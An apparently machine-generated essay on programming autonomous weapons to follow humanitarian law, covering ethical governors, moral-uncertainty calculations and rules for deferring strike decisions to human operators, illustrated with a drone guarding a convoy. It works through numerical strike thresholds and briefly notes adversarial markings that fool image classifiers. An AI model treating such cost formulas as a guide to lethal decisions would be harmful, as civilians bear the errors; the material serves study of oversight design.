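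If several options pass, the program ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, there is no attack. The earlier stages may use machine learning, but the tests are explicit rules, so an investigator can see which test an option failed.

As written, the tests can also block a lawful attack. Suppose a drone could bomb a nearly worthless shed at no risk to civilians, or an important ammunition store at a small risk. The program rejects the shed because bombing it would not achieve the commander's goals. It also rejects the store, which would achieve them, because the shed has the better ratio. Running the goals test first would fix this.

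Deciding how to value military advantage and civilian harm is a harder problem. Zurek and colleagues assume that unlawful targets have already been removed, and they call this valuation the key difficulty. Every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether to attack an enemy high command that is meeting in a hotel full of guests. The program needs a number for the point at which harm becomes excessive, and the law does not provide one. The researchers suggest that a commander could supply the values, or that a program could learn them from human-labelled examples. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental check of a formal model of this kind, but checking the model's reasoning does not show that its values are right.

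Zurek and colleagues also assume that the legal rules already reflect the relevant ethical considerations. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) disputes this, arguing that autonomous weapons could comply strictly with the law's rules and still go against its humanitarian spirit.

Other models focus on estimating harm. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) combines the timing, location and force of an attack in a structured description that a program can reason about. The model covers attacks *on* AI systems, so a governor could use it for a strike on an enemy's AI system but would need to adapt it for a strike on an ordinary truck. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* compares a version that counts only physical harm with one that adds psychological harm. Somebody must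 choose between these definitions before the program can classify any harm as excessive.

The estimates can also become unstable. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a human operator and an AI adviser assessing proportionality together. They began with a lawful balance between military advantage and expected harm, but under high uncertainty the advantage turned sharply negative while the expected harm stayed high. This is weak evidence about real operations because the fall came partly from the model's assumption that advantage depends on authority.

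### Checking only for protected people and objects

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's governor attempts too much. They call it "maximally just" because it reasons about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality and the rules of engagement. Their "minimally just" alternative leaves the choice of target to people. The weapon looks only for a short list of protected things, such as a red cross, a known hospital or a signal of surrender, and aborts the attack if one appears unexpectedly.

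This design cannot start an attack, so its only possible errors are missed warnings and needless aborts. But it would miss many wrongful attacks. Galliott and Scholz motivate the idea with incidents that include a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. An ordinary train carries no protected symbol, so the checker would have let the bomb continue unless its designers had added trains to the list.

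An enemy might also paint red crosses on its tanks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is unlawful, that militaries could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* symbols. If planners already know that a symbol is false, they can attack anyway. That works better for a building they have watched for weeks than for a truck painted that morning.

Subtle markings might also hide a real red cross from the software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which altered stop signs fooled an image classifier every time. In a second experiment they discuss, the same kind of signs did not fool a detector, a program that must first find the sign in the picture. They conclude that a universal trick is hard to imagine outside the laboratory, but they call for more research.

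*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes an existing related product, Athena AI, an Australian tool that identifies people and objects that a force may not target. It advises human operators instead of blocking the weapon. According to Scholz and Galliott in *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of their argument, Athena AI's maker worked with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that employed Scholz as chief scientist.

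### The convoy case with a governor

In the convoy case, the drone's classifier gives the vehicle beside the inhabited building a 0.9 probability of being military. If the commander has set the governor's threshold at 0.85, the governor records the target as identified and no longer takes the remaining doubt into account. It would do the same in a district where military vehicles are rare and the true probability is therefore much lower. With a threshold of 0.95, it would hold fire and could direct the drone closer for a better look.

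The governor next checks the prohibitions. The rules from Arkin's demonstrations do not forbid the attack, because the building is a home, not a hospital or a monument. The governor then needs an obligation to attack. If the orders are to engage vehicles that threaten the convoy, it must establish whether this one does. A vehicle driving towards the convoy may be attacking it or using the same road, and the classifier gives no information about the driver's intent.

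Even if the vehicle is hostile, the governor needs a count of the people in the building. Suppose the designers define low collateral damage as up to one expected death and medium as up to five, and the commander rates the target's necessity at 3. On the earlier figures, the governor permits the strike with five people inside (one expected death) and forbids it with thirty (six). With no headcount, the outcome depends on how the programmers chose to handle missing data. If they treat "no residents detected" as "no residents", the governor permits the strike because the data is missing.

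The program by Zurek and colleagues could work with probabilities instead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the building is empty, a 30% chance that it holds five people and a 20% chance that it holds thirty. If the strike would kill about a fifth of the people inside, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. This average doesn't show the 20% chance of killing about six people, and the drone would still need a source for the probabilities. The minimally just checker would find no protected symbol and do nothing, which leaves the decision to whoever or whatever chose the target.

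The governor resolves the conflict between the crew and the residents by always ranking prohibitions above obligations. None of these programs has a procedure for cases in which moral theories imply different rankings.

### What a second program costs

A checker that uses the same sensors as the first program also makes many of the same errors. Suppose each program mistakes five in every hundred ambulances for military targets. If their errors are independent, both fail for about one ambulance in 400. But if four of the first program's five errors come from mud on a camera that both programs use, both fail for at least four in every hundred. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested also shared many of their errors. A thermal camera or an independent map of hospitals would help more than a second program that reads the same image, although the map would not show an ambulance's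 current location.

A strict veto can also leave a force's own people unprotected. A needless veto usually means a lost opportunity when a drone is hunting enemy vehicles, but it can get soldiers killed when the drone is guarding a convoy. If twenty hostile vehicles approach over several months and the checker wrongly detects a protected sign on 10% of them, the drone would let about two through. Making the checker less sensitive would reduce this danger but also let more attacks on real ambulances proceed.

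Arkin's governor checks only lethal actions, so it never checks a decision to hold fire, however many people die as a result. Dennis and Fisher contrast such reactive designs with proactive ones, which can propose a different action. A robot at the Bristol Robotics Lab, for example, simulates what it and the people nearby might do, and leaves its task to intercept someone heading for danger. A convoy's program might similarly propose stopping, turning back or firing a warning shot. However, simulating more options takes time, and a later version of the Bristol robot examined only a limited number for practical reasons.

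A narrow checker is easier to verify. If its decision depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and engineers can test them all. With thirty facts, there are more than a billion. Larger programs need mathematical methods such as model checking, which searches a program's possible states for violations of a rule. Dennis and Fisher used model checking to verify that Ethan, a program for unmanned aircraft, chose a plan that broke an ethical principle only when every other available plan was worse. That guarantee covers the program's reasoning but not the accuracy of its evidence, so it would still hold if the aircraft mistook a school for a barracks.

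### Does the halting problem rule out ethical weapons?

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that no program can always make the right moral choice, even with complete information and a clear right answer. The argument relies on the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

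The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect halting checker exists. A programmer could use it to build a second program, which takes any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the checker predicts that it would stop, the second program runs forever; otherwise, the second program stops. When the second program is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in this case, so a perfect one cannot exist.

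Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem. An engineer whom the authorities suspect of sabotage delivers software that controls a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input could make it send a train towards workers on the track. The robot has complete information because it can read all the code. The engineer could write software that simulates another program for a limited number of steps, with longer inputs allowing more steps. If the other program stops within that limit, the software moves the switch and sends a train towards the workers. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone. The software is therefore dangerous if and only if the other program eventually stops. A robot that always judged the engineer correctly would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

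In the military version, a drone inspects the software of self-driving vehicles and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. By the same reasoning, any such drone will sometimes make the wrong choice or never reach a decision.

The theorem is correct, but it implies very little about ordinary targeting. It concerns a checker that must be right about *every possible program*. A drone that looks for a red cross or measures the distance to a school processes a limited amount of data and can stop after a fixed time, and it does not have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary software. It may well make mistakes, but they would come from a blurred image or a bad rule, not from the halting problem. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human would do better.

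A software checker can avoid the problem by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. It then never has to approve a dangerous program, though it will reject some harmless ones. Such mistakes are tolerable when deciding whether to install software, but not when rejection means killing the passengers. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the weapons themselves that would require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification.

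They also support a ban on autonomous weapons, but the theorem is a weak reason for one because it applies equally to software in cars and hospitals. Their more practical worry is that a government could cite the theorem to excuse an unlawful attack as mathematically unavoidable. That excuse would not work if a drone bombed a hospital marked on its own map.

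## How can a machine choose when moral theories disagree?

A rule checker such as the ethical governor can determine that a rule applies, but not which of two applicable rules should give way. In the example of the rocket launcher in the farmyard, a program whose rules forbid both killing bystanders and abandoning civilians it could save would have to reject every option. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in an earlier planner that treats morality as a constraint and may find no acceptable plan.

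The governor avoids this deadlock only because its prohibitions always outrank its obligations, a ranking that some moral theories reject. Researchers who study moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is right, look for ways to choose without first settling the dispute. One method is to add up an option's scores under different theories. Another is to check whether the decision-maker could defend the choice afterwards.

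### Adding up the theories' scores

The best-known method is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, set out at length. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to one theory. A credence is the degree of confidence in a theory, and the credences in all the theories add up to 1. Each option then gets a single score:

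expected choiceworthiness = sum over the theories of (credence in the theory × the option's choiceworthiness according to it)

The machine picks the option with the highest score. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives the example of someone who could tell a lie to avoid trivial social awkwardness. She has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, which rates telling the truth at 10 and lying at −100. She has a credence of two thirds in utilitarianism, which judges actions by total well-being and rates the truth at 1 and the lie at 2. Weighted by her credences, the truth scores 4 and the lie −32. She should therefore tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is probably right, because much more is at stake if Kantian ethics is correct.

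The formula only works if both theories measure value on the same scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) turns the formula into a reward for a learning program and warns that a theory measured in smaller units gets undue influence. There is no agreed rate for converting between lives saved and duties broken. The credences also weight each theory's values, so a small adjustment to them can change the machine's choice.

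### When an unlikely theory takes over

A moral theory that assigns high stakes to a choice can dictate the machine's decision even if the machine has almost no confidence in that theory. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two burning rooms. One contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the other, but there is a 50% chance that they have already left.

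The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that favours the second room, where it can expect to save two people. That theory rates the second room at −1 and the first at −2. The robot has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that gives it a near-absolute duty to the person it can see in the first room. This theory rates helping that person at −1,000 and leaving them at −10,000. Weighted by credence, the ratings total −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second. The robot therefore chooses the first room, even though it considers the theory favouring that room 99% likely to be wrong. With these ratings, it would make the same choice at any credence in that theory above about one in 9,000.

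Szabo and colleagues prove that the problem is general. However small a credence one picks, one can always add theories with no more than that credence that determine the ranking of the options. In a weapon, a theory that puts an enormous penalty on all killing could stop every strike, while one that puts an enormous value on national survival could justify almost any. Infinite stakes are worse because the formula may give no answer. Baker notes that an infinitely good score and an infinitely bad one have no defined sum. Engineers who want an absolute prohibition should therefore apply it before the calculation rather than enter it as an infinite penalty.

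The known remedies all have drawbacks. Szabo and colleagues suggest dropping the most extreme scores for each option, up to a fixed share of the total credence at each end. If the share is 10%, the theory with a credence of 0.01 has no effect on the robot's choice, but a theory with a credence of 0.11 could still determine it. They also consider using the median score, which prevents fanaticism entirely. However, once one theory has more than half the credence, the median is always that theory's score, whatever is at stake.

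Another remedy is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. In Baker's example, rescaling over the two options would make the Kantian objection to lying exactly as strong as the utilitarian preference for it. The agent would then lie, because it has more credence in utilitarianism. Baker argues that this insensitivity to stakes is too serious a flaw to accept.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested rescaling on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the program diverts it towards one person. They then added a "doomsday" option that would harm 300 people. The program would not choose this option under either theory, but adding it often changed the program's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extra option widened the range of utilitarian scores so much that rescaling almost erased the difference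 between the other two options. By the same logic, arming a drone with a huge bomb that it would not use under any theory could change whether it fires a small missile.

As an alternative, Ecoffet and Lehman let the theories vote with limited budgets. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of the number of people on the track. Voting also almost never selected a compromise that was neither theory's first choice.

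Credences could also depend on the circumstances. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose that a machine with little time to compute should give less credence to theories that require long predictions. They adjust the credences separately for each option and prove that the machine can then choose an option that every theory ranks below another. In their worked example, one theory rates two rooms at 1 and 0, and the other rates them at 4 and 3. Both rank the first room higher, but after the adjustment it scores 2.2 and the second scores 2.61.

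Szabo and Modgil think this is acceptable, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. However, the reversal in their example depends on where the second theory's scale begins. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's ratings would leave its ranking unchanged, but the first room would then win by 1 to 0. Such a reversal is a poor basis for choosing a strike when every theory ranks holding fire higher.

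### Asking whether the choice could be defended

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, proposes a method that does not need to combine theories into one score. He observes that companies rarely defend a fatal accident by saying that their policy maximised total benefit. Accident investigators don't ask about that either; they ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it next time. His method puts such questions before the decision:

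1. For each option, look for the possible outcomes in which it would be hardest to defend.
2. Imagine that one of these outcomes has happened, and look back at the whole course of events.
3. Ask whether the decision was right given what the decision-maker knew *at the time*, using the moral values they held then.
4. Choose an option that is defensible in every outcome. If there is none, choose the one whose most serious objection is the least serious.

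The third step distinguishes the method from simply avoiding regret. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building that never catches fire. The owner may regret the expense but can easily defend it, because there could have been a fire. An owner who decides against a far more expensive sprinkler system may also regret that decision after a fire, but can still defend it if a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

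### The machine version

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the method into a program. For every possible outcome of every action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable. It then compares this outcome with the outcomes of the other actions. An objection succeeds if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

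- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
- Was this action more likely than the other one to violate that principle?

For a theory that measures benefits, the questions become whether the other outcome was better and whether the other action had a higher expected benefit. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that have no successful objection against them. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

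The researchers tested the program on an imaginary automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would use the other students' data, and there is a 5% chance they would find out. When only passing the test counted, the program recommended the book. When the researchers added a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book broke the rule, so that action scored 0. Ignoring the book scored 0.3, because the student's 70% chance of failing was still open to objection. The program therefore ignored the book.

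With a single scale of benefits, this program picks the action with the highest expected benefit, because no objection to that action can pass the second question. It can therefore be just as unstable as an ordinary score. In another test, the researchers counted the other students' discovery as five times as bad as a pass was good, and the program ignored the book. The decision changes at 4.8, so at 4.7 the program would have recommended using the book. Retrospection adds something to ordinary scoring mainly when several theories compete.

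The program also departs from Hansson's rule for dilemmas. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of an indefensible massacre, and another has a 20% chance of an indefensible minor injury. Hansson would choose the second, because the worst objection to it is less serious. The program would choose the first, because it adds up the probability of objections without weighing their seriousness, which is a considerable defect in a weapon.

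### Planning several steps ahead

Many decisions come in sequences, such as whether to follow a vehicle, then whether to warn its occupants, then whether to fire. Engineers often model these as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. The model normally uses a single reward to measure success. In their 2025 paper, Kolker and colleagues introduce a *multi-moral* Markov decision process, which keeps a separate record for each moral theory. The record for one theory might be the total harm done, while the record for another might show only whether anyone broke the law.

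People rank the moral theories beforehand and may rank some equally. No objection can be made under a lower-ranked theory to a plan that is better under a higher-ranked one. The program first discards any plan that another plan equals or beats on every measure. It then applies retrospection to the remaining plans and picks the one with the lowest probability of successful objections, counted separately for each theory.

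The test problem is a well-known dilemma about stolen insulin. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his supply and will get more in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, he has a 60% chance of dying. He could take some from his neighbour Carla, who would then have a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes. The program produced these plans:

| Ranking of the theories | Hal's plan | Objection score |
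|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a ban on stealing without compensation first, Carla's life second | Steal and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 |

The ranking matters most here. If Carla's life comes first, Hal may not put her at any risk, however small, even to escape almost certain death. A top-ranked theory thus has the kind of control that makes fanaticism objectionable, although here people have openly granted it that control. Kolker and colleagues suggest that allowing compensation made the theft easier to defend, which would explain the fall from 0.237 to 0.147. But the run that allowed compensation also ranked Carla's life lower, which removes objections by itself, so the comparison doesn't show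 that compensation helped.

### The convoy case under both methods

To isolate the moral disagreement in the convoy case, suppose the drone has established that the vehicle is hostile. If it fires, there is still a 50% chance that the building is empty, a 30% chance that one resident dies and a 20% chance that six do. If it holds fire, there is a 40% chance that the vehicle kills five of the convoy's crew.

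One theory, with a credence of 0.8, counts every death equally. The other, with a credence of 0.2, counts only bystanders whom the drone kills. Each theory subtracts one point for each death it counts. For retrospection, the two theories rank equally and the 2023 rule applies.

| | Fire | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Score if every death counts | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Score if only bystanders killed by the drone count | −1.5 | 0 |
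| Expected choiceworthiness | **−1.5** | −1.6 |
| Probability of a successful objection | 0.5 | **0.4** |

Expected choiceworthiness narrowly favours firing, but retrospection favours holding fire because firing has a 50% chance of killing residents, while holding fire has a 40% chance of ending in crew deaths that a strike might have prevented.

Small changes make the two methods agree. If the second theory subtracts two points for each bystander, the score for firing drops to −1.8, and both methods recommend holding fire. If instead holding fire would certainly kill two of the crew, the expected number of crew deaths is still two, so the first method still recommends firing. Retrospection now recommends firing too, because every outcome of holding fire is open to objection. Hansson's original rule might well still recommend holding fire, since killing six residents is arguably harder to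 defend than failing to save two soldiers.

The credences do not affect the retrospection result. Even if the second theory had a credence of 0.01, its objections would count in full unless someone ranked it lower. If the theory that counts every death ranked first, the program would fire, and no objection would remain.

Neither calculation checks whether the strike is lawful, so designers would have to remove unlawful options first, for example with a governor.

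### Computing time, choice of theories and explanations

None of these tests involved a weapon. Ecoffet and Lehman used trolley problems on a grid, Kolker and colleagues used the library and the insulin dilemma, and the firefighting robot is only a worked example. The researchers also supplied the probabilities, which a drone would have to estimate during an attack.

Adding up scores takes almost no time once the scores exist. Predicting the consequences takes longer, especially when other people's reactions matter. Retrospection adds more computation because it compares the outcomes of each action with those of every other action. For two actions, this means nine comparisons per theory if each action has three outcomes, and a million if each has a thousand. The insulin planner needed only 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop for a problem with 286 combinations of situation and time. However,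 the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. If each step can go two ways, twenty steps allow about a million histories. Kolker and colleagues recommend their planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

Both methods leave the most contested choices to people. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer sets the credences, perhaps after a survey. A survey can show how many people accept a theory, but not whether it is right, and its questions may leave out conditions that matter in the field. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the people who must approve the system, such as owners, regulators or those it affects. In the convoy case, those affected include the building's residents, whom a military is unlikely to consult. Their planner also lets people limit how much the machine may give up for moral reasons in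 reaching its goal. In a weapon, somebody would have to decide how much of the mission to give up for the residents' safety.

Retrospection is easier to explain than expected choiceworthiness. An investigator who asks why the drone held fire would learn that a strike had a 50% chance of killing residents and that the alternative had a 40% chance of preventable crew deaths. The investigator could then dispute either figure, or the decision to rank the theories equally. With expected choiceworthiness, the investigator would get scores of −1.6 and −1.5, along with credences and a common scale that are much harder to justify. Kolker and colleagues argue that retrospection resembles the way people defend their decisions to each other, but they support this with examples rather than a study of whether people understand the program's explanations.

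## When should the weapon hand the decision to a person?

Both methods require people to set the credences or rank the theories before the mission, without knowing which cases will come up. Deferral lets a person judge the actual case during the mission. Designers still need a rule for when the weapon should defer and a default action in case nobody responds.

### What should trigger a request

The usual reason to hand over a decision is low confidence in the facts. Machine-learning researchers give a program a "reject option", which lets it leave an image unclassified when it would probably be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of error. Categories can overlap, as when an army and a bakery use the same model of truck, or an object can be unlike anything in the training data. Many classifiers cannot detect the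 second problem because they only compare the categories they know. A drone whose training images included no farm machinery could classify a crop sprayer as a rocket launcher with 95% confidence, so it needs a separate check for unfamiliar objects.

A confidence trigger also misses cases in which the facts are clear but the principles conflict. Suppose the drone above the farmyard identifies a rocket launcher with 99% confidence and correctly counts the four workers beside it. Its confidence is too high to trigger a handover, so it decides alone, even though people disagree about whether the strike is right.

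Research on civilian dilemmas suggests that this gap can be large. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement on what would be best for a person described in the dilemma was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Their agreement on which action was preferable was only 0.32 in one set of judgements and 0.36 in another.

Language models' answers can obscure such disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and eight models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People made the minority choice in about 17% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs, depending on the model. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could do so to express indecision. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. But if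 engineers measure uncertainty by how often a model changes its answer, a model like these will look certain about choices that divide people.

The weapon could also hand over the decision when moral theories recommend different actions. The two theories did so in the convoy case, so a drone with this trigger would ask the operator. Designers would need to set a minimum credence for a theory to count, however, because otherwise a single theory that forbids all killing would be enough to send every strike decision to the operator.

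A weapon could also hand the decision to a person when small changes to its readings or weights would move its score across the cut-off. To check, it would rerun the calculation with slightly different values, much as some classifiers in Hendrickx and colleagues' survey rotate an image to see whether the answer changes. This test would catch the dusty lens that lowers a reading from 0.9 to 0.89. But it would also interrupt the operator each time the shepherd stepped across the 100-metre line, and it would miss the attack on the ambulance, because that score stayed above the cut-off under every small change.

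The last trigger is a situation on a list drawn up in advance. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends writing such situations into the concept of operations, the military's description of how it will use a system. An unreliable drone near civilians would switch to closer human control, and a robot that had to choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian evacuate would ideally pass the choice to a teammate. An entry such as "civilians expected inside the blast radius" would send the farmyard case to a person however confident the weapon was. But the list only works for situations that people foresaw and the weapon can recognise.

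Hendrickx and colleagues describe a simple way to combine triggers, which is to ask a person whenever at least one applies. This leads to more requests than a single trigger would. If four triggers each apply independently to 10% of cases, the weapon asks in about 34% of cases.

### What asking costs

The classical reject-option rule, which Chow published in 1970, chooses whichever of yes, no or declining to answer has the lowest expected penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two categories whose errors carry equal penalties. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the program says yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, says no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between.

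A weapon's errors are not equally costly. Suppose a wrongful strike costs 100, a wrongful failure to strike costs 10, and asking a person costs 2. Assume for now that the person always answers correctly. If *p* is the probability that the target is lawful, the expected costs are:

- strike: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- hold fire: 10 × *p*
- ask: 2

Asking is cheaper than holding fire when *p* is above 0.2, and cheaper than striking when *p* is below 0.98. The weapon therefore asks between those values. The range shrinks as asking becomes more expensive:

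| Cost of asking | Hold fire | Ask | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| 8 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 10 | below 0.91 | never | above 0.91 |

The range of probabilities in which the weapon should ask a person disappears when the loss from asking exceeds about 9.1. At a probability of 0.91, striking and holding fire both have an expected loss of about 9.1, and at every other probability one of them has a lower expected loss.

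This is a serious weakness, because the main drawback of asking is delay. A thirty-second wait may do little harm when an enemy vehicle is two minutes from the convoy, but if the vehicle is ten seconds away, the answer comes too late. Asking then has the same result as holding fire and also takes up the operator's attention. The rule therefore stops the weapon from asking when delay would do the most harm, which may also be when a mistake would kill the most people.

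The formulas in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) can allow for delay doing more harm if the target really is hostile. If asking carries a penalty of 8 for a lawful target but only 2 for an unlawful one, the weapon asks when the probability that the target is lawful is between 0.5 and 0.92. This range is much wider than if the penalty were always 8, but it only delays the problem.

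The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable when a program has to estimate them from data. Suppose the convoy drone gives a vehicle a score of 0.99 in the district where only one vehicle in ten is military. Corrected for that district as before, the probability that the vehicle is military is about 0.92, so about one in twelve such vehicles would be civilian. With a penalty of 2 for asking, the drone should ask, but it would strike if it used the uncorrected score.

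*MOBA* (2019) points out that somebody must also put a number on how bad each outcome is. Designers who cannot do this for a wrongful strike could instead cap the error rate for decisions the weapon makes alone, or the share of cases it may refer to a person. To set either limit, they must still judge how much harm is tolerable.

### Doubt about civilians is not a cost

As written, the rule would sometimes permit unlawful strikes. When the penalty for asking is 10, it permits a strike on a person who has an 8% chance of being a civilian, because holding fire has a higher average penalty. If a commander raised the penalty for a missed target from 10 to 100, a weapon that could not ask would strike anyone more likely than not to be a target.

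The legal presumption of civilian status applies however valuable the target is, because doubt about a person's status does not shrink when the target is more valuable. Designers should therefore apply the presumption as a hard constraint before the weapon weighs the consequences of its options. While doubt remains, the weapon may hold fire or ask the operator, but it may not strike. Weighing consequences can then determine only whether a request is worth the operator's time.

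The law sets no probability at which doubt ends, so people must still decide what evidence the weapon needs. The constraint also applies to the operator, whose view may be no better than the drone's and so leave the same doubt.

### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking, but people make mistakes too, and more in some cases than in others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a program learns from past cases whether its own answer or the person's is likely to be better. In the paper's example, a program is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment. An ordinary reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

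The reject option is provably a special case of learning to defer. If the person's expected error is the same in every case, it acts as a fixed penalty for asking the person, and the two methods are equivalent.

In the weapon example, suppose the operator is working from a dark, grainy video. The operator wrongly approves 5% of unlawful targets and wrongly refuses 10% of lawful ones. The expected cost of asking is then:

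2 + 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 7 − 4*p*

The weapon now hands the decision to a person when the probability is between 0.5 and about 0.97, instead of between 0.2 and 0.98. At a probability of 0.3, holding fire has an expected loss of 3 and asking a person has one of 5.8, so the weapon holds fire. The legal constraint would still have to come first.

To learn when to defer to a person, a system needs records of correct answers, and wars produce few. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. Moral conflicts may have no agreed correct answer to learn from.

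A weapon would also learn mainly from the cases it refers to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, using a system that passes some of a language model's answers to experts. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If early results make the model look more reliable than it is, the system stops referring similar answers and never corrects its estimate. They propose assuming that the model is inaccurate until there is enough evidence otherwise, which produces many requests for review at first. A military could do this in exercises, where unnecessary requests do little harm.

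### How many requests one operator can handle

Suppose an operator takes an average of 30 seconds to answer a request, and each drone sends one every ten minutes on average. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a drone in a group of ten waits about a minute for its answer. With sixteen drones the average wait is two and a half minutes, and with nineteen it is ten minutes, although the operator is still idle 5% of the time. An enemy vehicle driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers two and a half kilometres in two and a half minutes, so sixteen drones may already be too many.

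In practice, requests for a human decision would often come in bursts, because fog or a new enemy decoy would confuse many drones at once. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) warns that even one person supervising three weapons risks overload in fast-moving combat, though it gives no measurements. The number of weapons one person can safely supervise depends on how often the weapons refer decisions and how hard those decisions are, so a single ratio of drones to operators would be of little use.

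The system by Saketos and colleagues takes the queue of requests into account when deciding whether to ask a person. It compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from adding one more request, including the delay to later ones. When the queue is full, the system cannot refer anything. That makes sense for customer questions, but in a weapon it creates a new kind of instability. A drone might refer a strike beside a house at noon and decide an identical case alone five minutes later, only because other drones had sent requests in the meantime.

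Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop the assumption that experts never make mistakes, however long they work. One of their simulated experts starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95%, then declines towards 50% as cases accumulate. Their program tracks the person's workload and leaves more cases to the machine as the person tires. It outperformed methods that ignore fatigue, but only in tests with simulated people. If a military copied it, its weapons would decide more by themselves at the end of an operator's shift. Bringing in a fresh operator would be a better response.

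### What the request must contain

Operators need enough time and information to make a real decision. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, compare a badly timed request to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a dangerous situation on a motorway. The person gets the blame for a failure they had no chance to prevent. A convoy drone should therefore request a decision when an approaching vehicle is two kilometres away rather than 200 metres. At 60 kilometres an hour, that gives the operator two minutes instead of twelve seconds.

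The request should also include the reason for handing over the decision. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* proposes that robots signal explicitly when they are uncertain and when a situation is morally fraught. An operator who learns that the drone cannot tell whether the truck is military knows to look for more evidence. If the drone has identified the truck but the strike might kill residents, another look at the truck will not help the operator decide.

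The person may have more options than approving or refusing an attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues recount a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters shot at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that might have contained families. The soldiers considered destroying the building, entering it to target the fighters directly, and withdrawing. A request only for permission to destroy the building would have left out the other two options.

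For the convoy, a useful request might therefore contain:

- live video, the location, and the time left before the vehicle reaches the convoy
- the probability that the vehicle is military, corrected for local conditions, and any evidence that it is hostile
- the estimated number of people in the building, as a range, with the age of the information
- the trigger that caused the request
- the available actions, including a warning shot and stopping the convoy
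- what the drone will do if nobody answers, and when

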